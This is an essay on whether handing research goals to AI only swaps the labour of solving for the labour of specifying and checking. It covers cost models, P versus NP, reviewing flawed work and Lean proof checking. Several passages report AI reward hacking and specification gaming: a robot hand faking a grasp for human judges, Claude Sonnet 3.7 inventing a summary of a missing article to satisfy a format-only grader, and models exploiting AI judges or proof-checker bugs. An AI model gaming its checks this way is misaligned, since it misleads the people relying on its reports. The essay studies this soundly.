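# Does delegating a research goal to an AI inherit the difficulty of specifying the goal?

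## Stating a goal and producing what meets it

To delegate a goal is to describe a result and leave someone else to work out how to reach it. A client who asks an engineer for "a good bridge" cannot design one, or list every way a bridge can be bad, such as swaying in a crosswind, rusting where inspectors can't reach, being expensive to repaint, or taking traffic to the wrong part of town. Yet people who commission bridges mostly get usable ones. AI systems now take on research assignments of this kind, including proofs, programs and experiments. Delegating this work may remove the hard part, or it may only replace the difficulty of finding a good answer with the difficulty of saying what a good answer would be.

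The *intended goal* is what the client wants, whether or not the client can put it into words. The *stated test* is the criterion someone uses to accept or score results, such as a load rating, a budget or an inspector's signature. A *candidate* is any result that someone offers as meeting the goal, such as a drawing, a proof or a paper. The *generator* is the person or AI that produces candidates, and the *evaluator* is the person, program or AI that applies the stated test to them. The engineer receives the stated test and has to guess the rest of the intended goal.

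### What delegation costs

Suppose that producing a good design oneself would take P hours of skilled work. Delegation replaces those hours with W hours for writing the test and A hours for applying it to one candidate. If the evaluator goes through n candidates before one passes, the person delegating spends W + nA, plus whatever the generator charges. Delegation saves labour when that total is well below P. It *inherits the difficulty* of specifying the goal when W + nA comes to about P or more, for a test reliable enough to act on. The condition about reliability matters, because any test becomes cheap if nobody minds its being wrong. A client can always glance at the drawings and say they look fine. (For a client who could never design a bridge, P is what a competent designer would spend.)

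Extra work on W can reduce the work on A. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the examples of a competition problem with an answer key and a programming exercise with a thorough set of test cases. Once someone has prepared the key or the tests, each check takes almost no effort. This suits AI, since a machine can produce thousands of candidates.

Failed candidates also take effort. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who delegates a task spends effort checking the result and redoes the task whenever the check catches an error. If the AI succeeds four times in five, the check catches every error, and checking takes three tenths of the effort of doing the task, the worker spends on average half the original effort (0.3 + 0.2). If checking takes eight tenths, delegating saves nothing, even though the AI is as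 good as before. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can also switch the worker's preferred choice between doing the task, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without checks.

When checking is expensive, people may accept an AI's work unchecked rather than do it themselves, and the difficulty they avoided comes back later as a defect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen on a large scale, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They call the region where automation is cheap and verification unaffordable the "Runaway Risk Zone". Their forecast depends on verification staying tied to human hours, but Wei's answer keys show that for some tasks verification doesn't have to be.

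In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) asks how the human share of the work grows with the size of the task. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions. The agent can guess the routine ones from what it already knows about what people want, but the human has to specify the novel ones and also check and correct the output. In a simulation with 30% novel decisions, human effort came to 0.84 units per decision with a mediocre agent and 0.36 with a much better one. Specification accounts for 0.30 of that 0.36, and better execution by the agent does not reduce that part. With 80% novel decisions and the mediocre agent, the human spent about two units per decision, twice the effort Liang assigns to the task itself.

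Those figures follow from the effort per unit that Liang chose, and Liang acknowledges assuming that effort grows in proportion to size. It might grow more slowly, since one high-level instruction can settle many small decisions, and an agent that learned its client's preferences during the job would need fewer instructions as it went. Still, the model explains why the bridge client needs only three words. The engineer already knows most of what "good" means from building codes, professional training and thousands of existing bridges, while a research goal comes with fewer precedents.

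### Three ways to specify a goal

A *formal condition* is a statement that a mechanical procedure can decide, such as that a bridge's deck sags less than five centimetres under a forty-tonne lorry, or that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by the rules. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) listed a definite criterion, with a mechanical way of applying it, as the first characteristic of a well-structured problem. Designing a house, one of his examples of an ill-structured problem, starts with neither. A formal condition covers only what it mentions, so a bridge that ends in a swamp can still meet the sag limit. Meeting a condition also doesn't show that it was the right one to choose.

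Simon thought that the world hardly ever supplies well-structured problems, and that people make them by preparing messier ones for a solver. He saw merit in the claim that much of the effort goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the resulting problem. If preparation were all of the work, delegation would save almost nothing. Simon argued against this extreme version because it implies that a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem.

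A *scoring procedure* gives each candidate a number, so an evaluator can rank candidates that all fall short of perfection. A bridge might earn points for traffic capacity and years of service and lose them for cost. Someone has to choose which quantities to count and how to weigh them against each other, and the generator can sacrifice anything the score leaves out without losing points. People often use a score in place of a formal condition that is correct but useless as guidance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, describes a case from the dungeon game NetHack. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a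 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and got no nearer to winning.

The remaining option is an *appeal to judgement*, which names a judge instead of a criterion, such as a bridge that the city's chief engineer would approve or a paper that reviewers would accept. It is quick to write and can cover qualities that nobody knows how to define. But it leaves the judge's standards almost entirely unstated, so the generator has to guess them, and the judge may discover them only on seeing a candidate that violates them. Judges can also be wrong about what they are seeing. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers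 fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, compares evaluators for AI-written code in much the same way. It finds that automatic tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are also cheap and cover more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts have good coverage and are hard to fool, but they are too expensive to use at the scale of AI training.

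Whichever form a client picks, some constraints will seem too obvious to mention. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents working from incomplete instructions, found that unclear constraints made agents less likely to comply, and that agents seldom asked for clarification, whereas an engineer who was unsure whether she could close the river to shipping would phone to ask. For users with little time, the study recommends writing down first what the agent may and may not do, then the result they want, and then the information needed to achieve it.

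### Older versions of the question

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates answers that the soul recollects what it learned before birth. A more modest answer is that people can know how to recognise something without knowing how to produce it, as a chess player can recognise checkmate without knowing how to force it. The P versus NP problem in computer science concerns a formal version of this gap.

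Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that the modest answer does not always work. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they described "wicked" problems, whose formulation already contains the solution. For example, stating the problem of poverty precisely requires deciding what causes it, and anyone who decides that the cause is poor schooling has already chosen better schooling as the remedy.

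Frederick Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that the hardest part of building software is deciding exactly what to build. In his experience, clients do not know what they want and have usually not thought about the problem in the detail that a specification needs. He thought they could not specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended quick prototypes.

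If a client learns what to ask for by looking at candidates, as Brooks's remedy assumes, then writing the test overlaps with producing the design, and nobody can finish W before the generator starts. For Rittel and Webber's wicked problems, the overlap may be complete. For other problems, a fast generator helps with the specification as well as the design. A client who can look over twenty rough versions in an afternoon will find the missing requirements sooner, but still has to notice what is wrong with each version.

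### Training and selection on scores

With AI agents, the stated test also shapes the generator. Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For one kind of coding task, the Qwen Team start from a real repair that programmers made to public software. They separate the repair from the tests that came with it, restore the software to its broken state, and reward the model if its own repair passes the tests. Before using a task, they confirm that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

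Selection also favours whatever scores well. Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and keep the better ones, and an agent working on a task may produce hundreds of candidates and submit the one with the best score. *Optimisation pressure* is the combined strength of this training, searching and selecting. As it increases, the agent does more of whatever raises the score, including things the person who wrote the test never considered.

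*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the intended goal and the stated test that developers use to train or select an AI. The Qwen Team found examples in their own coding tasks. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions that the model could not open, and some tests counted a typo as the correct output. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the stated test in a way that does not serve the intended goal. It happens once a generator finds a flaw in the test, which can go unnoticed for years before then.

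In the best-known case, researchers trained an agent on the score of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. The agent's only information about the race was the score, and it was not deliberately sabotaging the race, which would be a separate problem. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed scores like this one from constraints that nobody wrote down, because the two need different repairs. A flawed score has to be replaced, while a missing constraint usually requires a change to the agent's environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

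Language models do this in office work as well as in games. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model had to complete a set of tasks, such as summarising an article, but the file describing one task was empty. The grading program checked only for an answer in the right format, and the model had this information. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the nonexistent article. The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tests more often, by 32% to 170%.

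Experiments that keep a second, hidden score can show when a model meets the stated goal but not the intended one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles, with one reward that the model could observe and another that also reflected safety. Training on the observed reward widened the gap between the two rewards, because the models settled early on strategies that earned the observed reward and did not go on to find safer ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used number puzzles, in which a program can check the arithmetic separately from the tests that the model sees. When about 1.2% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed reward hacking, reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour until test scores rose and correct answers collapsed. Both set-ups are deliberately small and depend on a reliable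 second score, which a client with a real research goal usually lacks.

Better tests do help. The Qwen Team added a judge that screens out badly specified tasks and a monitor that checks how the model reaches its answer, to catch shortcuts such as looking up the published repair. Across three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model passed through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team does not expect the improvement to last, because it thinks a capable enough model will outgrow any fixed test. If so, W recurs, because developers have to redo the test when they train a stronger generator.

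## The argument that checking is easier than producing

The case for delegating a research goal rests on the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much harder it is to produce a good candidate than to recognise one. If the gap is wide, a client can leave the harder work of producing candidates to an AI and do only the checking, which is the A in W + nA. Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this gap since the early 1970s, and optimists about delegation often start from that version.

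### Problems with quick checks

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person with no better method can try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will find that the twenty-third, 83, divides it exactly, giving 97. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication.

As numbers get longer, the work of finding factors by trial division grows much faster than the work of checking them by multiplication. For a number with d digits, the multiplication takes at most about d² small steps, while trial division may have to go through candidates up to the square root, which is about 10^(d/2). Adding two digits makes the search about ten times longer but barely affects the multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover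 them. A computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Mathematicians know much faster methods than trial division, but none that could factor a number that size on an ordinary computer.

Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length d, such as d² or d³. The class P (unrelated to the P hours of skilled work in the cost formula) contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a fairly short piece of evidence, called a *certificate*, that an efficient method can check. More precisely, a problem is in NP if it has an efficient checker V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V(x, c) accepts some certificate c, whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of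 x. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is an instance of an NP problem, and 83 is a certificate for it.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, whenever people can check an answer efficiently they can also find one efficiently. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, after 55 years, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Anthropic and then OpenAI had just released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

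A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether a client should delegate. It would establish that some problems in NP have no efficient method for their worst cases as the inputs get longer, but the client's problem has a fixed size and may not be a worst case. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can compute efficiently whatever they can verify efficiently. Fortnow thinks that, in the looser sense, AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, without breaking the codes that protect data.

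### Making a solver out of a checker

In one sense, anyone who has a fast checker already has a solver. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a *universal search* that runs every possible program side by side and passes each output to the checker until the checker accepts one. A program ℓ bits long gets about one step in every 2^ℓ, so shorter programs get more of the time. If some program of length ℓ would produce a valid solution in T steps, including the time to check it, Levin's search finds a solution within about 2^ℓ × T steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so the search is slower than the best possible program by at most a constant factor.

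The constant is enormous. For a program of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, it is 2^100, which is roughly 1.3 × 10^30. A computer running the search at 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for each step the program takes. If P equals NP, Levin's search is already an efficient way, in the formal sense, to find solutions that exist, but it is too slow to use. Basu and Sabin make the milder point that a proof of P = NP need not provide a practical shortcut.

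A mathematician, or an AI trained on mathematics, avoids most of the searching by trying likely candidates first. So a client with a perfect checker still needs good guesses.

### Buying phones and reviewing papers

Most people who expect delegation to work rely more on experience than on complexity theory. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) mentions NP and then gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and shoppers can work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. Wei makes the same comparison for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but very little time to try out.

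Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, has sometimes summed up the view as "verification is easier than generation". The summary appears in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disagrees with the view.

Leike applies the idea to AI with an example about bugs in code. If a language model writes a large program, a human reviewer has little hope of finding every bug. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes that line fail, the reviewer can often confirm the bug even though they would never have found it. Leike expects academic research, including alignment research, to work similarly.

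Leike admits some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but forging one without the secret key is very hard. Cryptographers designed them that way. People sometimes have to invent an easy way to check, and the work of inventing it belongs in W.

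### Programs that halt

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the appeal to P versus NP assumes most of what it is meant to support. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth calls this "rather a less impressive claim" and gives an example of a task for which producing is easier than checking.

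Checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. It is much harder to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Someone can run it, and if it stops they have their answer. If it is still running after a year, they have learned very little, because it might stop the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will halt, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D halts. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such H can exist.

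One commenter answered that a client can reject work that is too hard to judge. Suppose the client asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, which clearly qualifies. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the client can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a client who receives a program that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic can send it back and ask for another.

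A different comment suggested a good enough test: accept only programs without loops or recursion, since these always halt. The test also rejects many programs that halt, which is fine if the client wants any halting program at all, but is a problem if the program must do something specific, such as sort a list of any length. Sorting requires a loop or something equivalent, so the client would have to find a more permissive test that is still reliable.

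Another reply was that complexity theorists compare classes of problems, such as P and NP, and that one problem can have many *proof systems*, or conventions about what counts as evidence and how to check it. In the halting example the convention is fixed, and the only evidence is the program itself. If people may choose the convention, checking never has to be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the submitted evidence and run the generator's method again. This trivial fact is why P lies inside NP. The substantial claim is that some problems have a proof system that makes checking feasible even though no feasible method of finding exists. A client who ran the method again would save no labour and would reproduce any mistake in it. Such mistakes don't arise in the mathematical argument, where the method is assumed to be correct.

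A client can also require the generator to supply a proof. In complexity theory, as one commenter put it, verifying means checking a proof of a solution, and the generator in Wentworth's example provides none. A client could ask for a program together with a proof that it halts, and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. A *semiprime*, a number with exactly two prime factors, is a smaller example. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime, short of factoring it. Checking becomes easy if the generator also supplies the two primes.

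These replies answer the halting example as an argument against delegation, because clients can reject unclear work and insist on evidence. But both remedies work only if the generator can find a clearly good candidate, or evidence short enough to check. One reply defended the example by attributing the difficulty to the words "for all", since a verifier that must be right about every possible input has a much harder job than a generator that needs one success.

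### Reported flaws and unfound ones

Suppose an auditor has a list of 40 payments and suspects that some of them add up to exactly the amount missing from an account. If a colleague picks out seven payments, the auditor can add them up in a minute. But if the colleague reports that no combination works, the auditor may have no similarly quick way to check. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) combinations of 40 payments. Cleverer methods shorten the search, but there is no known form of short proof that would confirm every such "no" as the lists get longer. Whether one exists is another open question, called NP versus coNP, and most complexity theorists expect that it doesn't.

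The claim that a design has no flaws resembles the colleague's "no". The discussion of Wentworth's post turned to computer security, where an attacker needs only one weakness but a reviewer has to consider the whole program. Pessimists argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. They said reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

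The optimists conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but argued that this matters less than it seems because a correct report of a hole is usually easy to confirm, and AI systems can write the reports. If the client can't follow the reasoning in a report, whoever wrote it can demonstrate the hole by attacking the system. One optimist asked for an example of a real vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, did not qualify, because laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

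The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. They also cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. That comparison is not very convincing because, as another commenter observed, jurors may have misunderstood or ignored the criteria they were supposed to apply.

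Some direct evidence that reports of flaws help comes from an experiment Leike describes. People looked for flaws in summaries, and those who saw critiques from a language model found more than those who did not. Leike also warns that an assistant may miss some of the bugs in a program, and agrees with a questioner that proving that a bug exists can take a complicated test case, which itself needs checking.

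A client can often confirm a reported flaw easily, but that doesn't let them confirm that no flaws remain. One commenter described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, the client fixes it and the AI looks again. Each round improves the work, but when the reports stop, the client can't tell whether the work has no flaws left or the AI just can't find them. Some flaws are also easy to remove individually but hard to remove together. A medical test can avoid false positives by never diagnosing the disease, or false negatives by always diagnosing it, but avoiding both takes a good test.

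### Learning to recognise a good cipher

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key. In an online debate about whether AI could take over research, one participant compared the effort of designing AES with the effort of learning what a good cipher is. That learning consisted largely of discovering the attacks a cipher has to withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker studies how small changes in a message affect the scrambled output. The participant guessed that designing AES, once this knowledge was available, took perhaps a tenth of the effort of acquiring it.

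The figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, W for "find a good cipher" was about ten times the effort of producing the cipher. Someone who delegated the goal to an AI before that knowledge existed would have handed over the smaller part of the work. Once the knowledge exists, designers can reuse it for every later cipher, so the work per cipher falls.

The sceptic's opponent maintained that recognising a good cipher is still easier than generating one, and that recognising an attack is easier than inventing one. Both positions can be true, because the opponent describes the work of an expert who already has the test, while the sceptic includes the work of developing it. The sceptic added that cryptographers still can't prove AES secure. They trust it because many capable people have tried and failed to break it.

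New searchers can weaken that kind of trust. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the new attack works against seven. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, it is about 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on seven rounds, but it doesn't let anyone read data protected by the full cipher.

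eSecurity Planet reports that the model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK attack. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* adds that researchers spent weeks validating the model's findings. This counts against the claim that reported flaws are easy to confirm. A programmer can prove that a security hole exists by using it to break in, but many cryptographic attacks would take far too long to run, so experts have to check them by reasoning.

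At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards the US government had chosen to protect data from future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that, at the sizes people use, the new attack is far slower than known attacks, which are already too slow to matter. A panel of 21 cryptographers calculated that the new attack would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. The panel also thought it reasonable to expect improvements, and Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. The experts could confirm the reported weakness but could not settle how much it will eventually matter.

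Two days later, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, which does not affect RSA, the encryption method based on factoring.

### Refrigerators and hired programmers

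In a 2024 post, Wentworth takes a less optimistic view of shopping, expecting most household goods, such as refrigerators, keyboards and food containers, to be bad in ways that buyers don't notice. If checking were generally easy, buyers would have spotted these faults, and there would be far fewer easy improvements left to make. Wentworth gives the example of a badly placed chair, desk and screen, which make people hold their heads at an awkward angle without thinking about it. Their necks start to hurt hours later, and it takes some investigation to trace the pain to the furniture.

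Several people answered that the main properties of these objects are easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a chair holds their weight, a bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds pepper, even if they couldn't make one. Wentworth agreed, but replied that people usually can't easily check all the properties that matter to them.

A stronger answer is that checking may be hard and still be easier than producing. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against delegation only if the buyer could build a better one more easily than find the faults, and almost nobody could. This answer works well for refrigerators because the buyer needs one anyway and can live with an imperfect one. It is less reassuring when an unnoticed fault would do serious harm, because the client can then also choose not to use the result at all.

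Another commenter questioned whether complexity theory has anything to do with refrigerators. Some mathematical problems are hard to check because of the amount of computation. For example, confirming how many solutions a large logical formula has may require trying every possible assignment of true and false, a method that is hopelessly slow but easy to write down. Nobody can write down any method, fast or slow, for answering "which refrigerator is best for me?" More computing power doesn't help, because the buyer has no stated test to run. If they could write a formula that quickly turned each refrigerator's features into a score for how well it would serve them, they could score every model in the shop and buy the one with the highest score.

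In Wentworth's other example, someone building an app pays a contractor to write part of it and receives a large chunk of code. The client wants to know whether the code does what they intended and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to check both, but the client must first write the intention in a formal language, which Wentworth thinks can take as much work as writing the code. The contractor also has an advantage over the client, because someone writing code can stick to techniques they understand, while someone checking it has to deal with whatever techniques the writer used.

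In reply, one commenter divided hard-to-check code into two kinds. With the first, the reviewer can't tell whether the code is right, and a good reviewer asks for an explanation or a simpler version. The second is dangerous because the reviewer is confident but wrong. The commenter expected good reviewers to make that mistake rarely, and thought a system designed to tolerate errors could survive it. Whether the mistake is rare enough depends on how much bad work the reviewer sees.

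### How much accepted work is good

Let p be the share of candidates that are good, t the rate at which the evaluator accepts good ones, and f the rate at which the evaluator accepts bad ones. A share pt of all candidates is then both good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and accepted anyway. The chance that an accepted candidate is good is therefore

P(good | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

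Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator accepts every good candidate and only 1% of bad ones. Of a million candidates, 100 would be good and 999,900 bad. The evaluator would accept all 100 good ones and 9,999 bad ones, so only about 1% of the accepted candidates would be good. If half of the candidates had been good, about 99% of those accepted by the same evaluator would have been good.

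| Share of candidates that are good (p) | Good ones accepted (t) | Bad ones accepted (f) | Accepted ones that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% | about 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.001% | about 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 1% | about 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 30% | about 77% |

This helps to explain why delegation looks easy when the example is shopping. Most phones on sale already work, because manufacturers have reputations to protect and shops have to take back broken ones, so a quick inspection only has to catch the occasional faulty phone. Good answers to a hard research question may be much rarer among the candidates, in which case most of the answers that pass an equally accurate inspection will be bad.

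Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see what would help. The odds that an accepted candidate is good are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so the evaluator affects them only through the ratio of t to f. An evaluator strict enough to reject nine good candidates out of ten doesn't lower that ratio if the strictness also divides f by at least ten. This is why it can help to send back borderline piles of sand. The search takes longer, however, because the client needs on average 1/(pt) candidates for each good one accepted. In the example, that means 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000, which is tolerable when a computer does the checking but impractical when each check takes an expert an hour.

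A second evaluator can also help. If two evaluators each accept 1% of bad candidates and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01%, and half of the candidates that pass both are good. The second evaluator adds almost nothing if both miss the same flaws.

The value of f depends on the generator, because f is an average over the bad candidates that the generator produces. Suppose that 98% of the bad candidates are obviously bad, and the evaluator rejects them all. The other 2% look plausible, and the evaluator accepts half of those. The average is the 1% used above. Now suppose that developers train the generator to produce more of whatever the evaluator accepted, until the obvious failures disappear and every remaining bad candidate looks plausible. Then f rises from 1% to 50%, even though the evaluator is as skilled as before.

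The first round of selection in this example raises the share of good work from 0.01% to about 1%. The next round raises it only to about 2%, because a good candidate is now just twice as likely as a bad one to be accepted. The example assumes that each new batch has the same share of good work as the candidates accepted in the previous round, which is only roughly true of real training. It still illustrates how early rounds of optimisation can produce a large improvement that later rounds can't repeat.

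Further rounds would still help slowly, as long as the evaluator accepts good candidates more often than plausible bad ones. But there may be a kind of bad candidate that the evaluator accepts every time, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. No number of rounds can make that evaluator favour good work over this kind of candidate. If the bad kind is also easier for the generator to find, it will make up most of what the client receives.

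One pessimistic argument is that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would convince a reader are also correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. A generator that looks only for convincing documents would therefore almost always return a wrong one. A critic replied that the argument would apply equally to human authors, who do sometimes convince readers by being right. People usually arrive at a convincing document by trying to work out the answer, rather than by picking one at random, so their convincing documents are correct far more often than that fraction suggests.

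How well an AI does on this measure depends on what its training rewarded, which the client may not know. The client wouldn't need to know if the evaluator accepted no bad candidates, since f would stay at zero whatever the generator produced. Programs that check formal proofs come close to this, but only for the exact statement they are given.

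## A theorem statement as the goal

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For most of its history, the goal was easy to state, but proposed proofs were very hard to judge. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize offered in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. In the cost formula, W was tiny, but A was months of expert work.

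A *proof checker* is a program that inspects every step of a proof. With one, a client can write a one-line goal and accept a proof of any length without checking it by hand, so if delegation saves labour anywhere in research, it should do so here.

### What Lean checks

Lean, the checker behind the results below, is a programming language for writing both statements and proofs. Mathematicians *formalise* a proof by writing it in such a language with every step explicit. A Lean proof is an object that has to fit its statement. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, checks that each part of the object has the right form. The check is the same whether the author found the object by insight or by guessing. *Type Checking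 in Lean 4* explains that people who rely on a Lean proof need to trust only the kernel that checked it, and that a determined amateur can write another kernel for a second check.

A client also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean has three standard *axioms*, statements it accepts without proof. An author can add more, or put the placeholder "sorry" where a step is missing. A tool called comparator checks for both. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, any proof it accepts establishes the statement given in a separate reference file, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check.

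Kernels can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. It contained no "sorry", but Lean accepted it only because of a bug in its kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), add that a proof could exploit the bug even under comparator. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

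Another fault lay outside the kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that one of Lean's text-handling functions gave an empty result by its logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof needs an extra axiom that treats the output of compiled code as correct, and a client who prints the list of axioms will see it.

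Faults like these matter more when the generator is an AI under strong optimisation pressure, because an AI rewarded for passing Lean's checks gains as much from exploiting a kernel bug as from finding a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra precautions when a proof might be misleading rather than just mistaken. Still, developers can fix each fault once for all users, and two independent kernels seldom miss the same error, so the rate f at which the evaluator accepts bad proofs stays very close to zero.

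### Three results from 2026

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people contributed the one-line goal, occasional advice about priorities and some encouragement, but no other mathematics or Lean code. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages. The Lean version has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, a fifth of them generated boilerplate. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover it themselves. They did have to supply everything that a human reader fills in without noticing, as well as the theory that Lean's main community library, Mathlib, did not yet contain.

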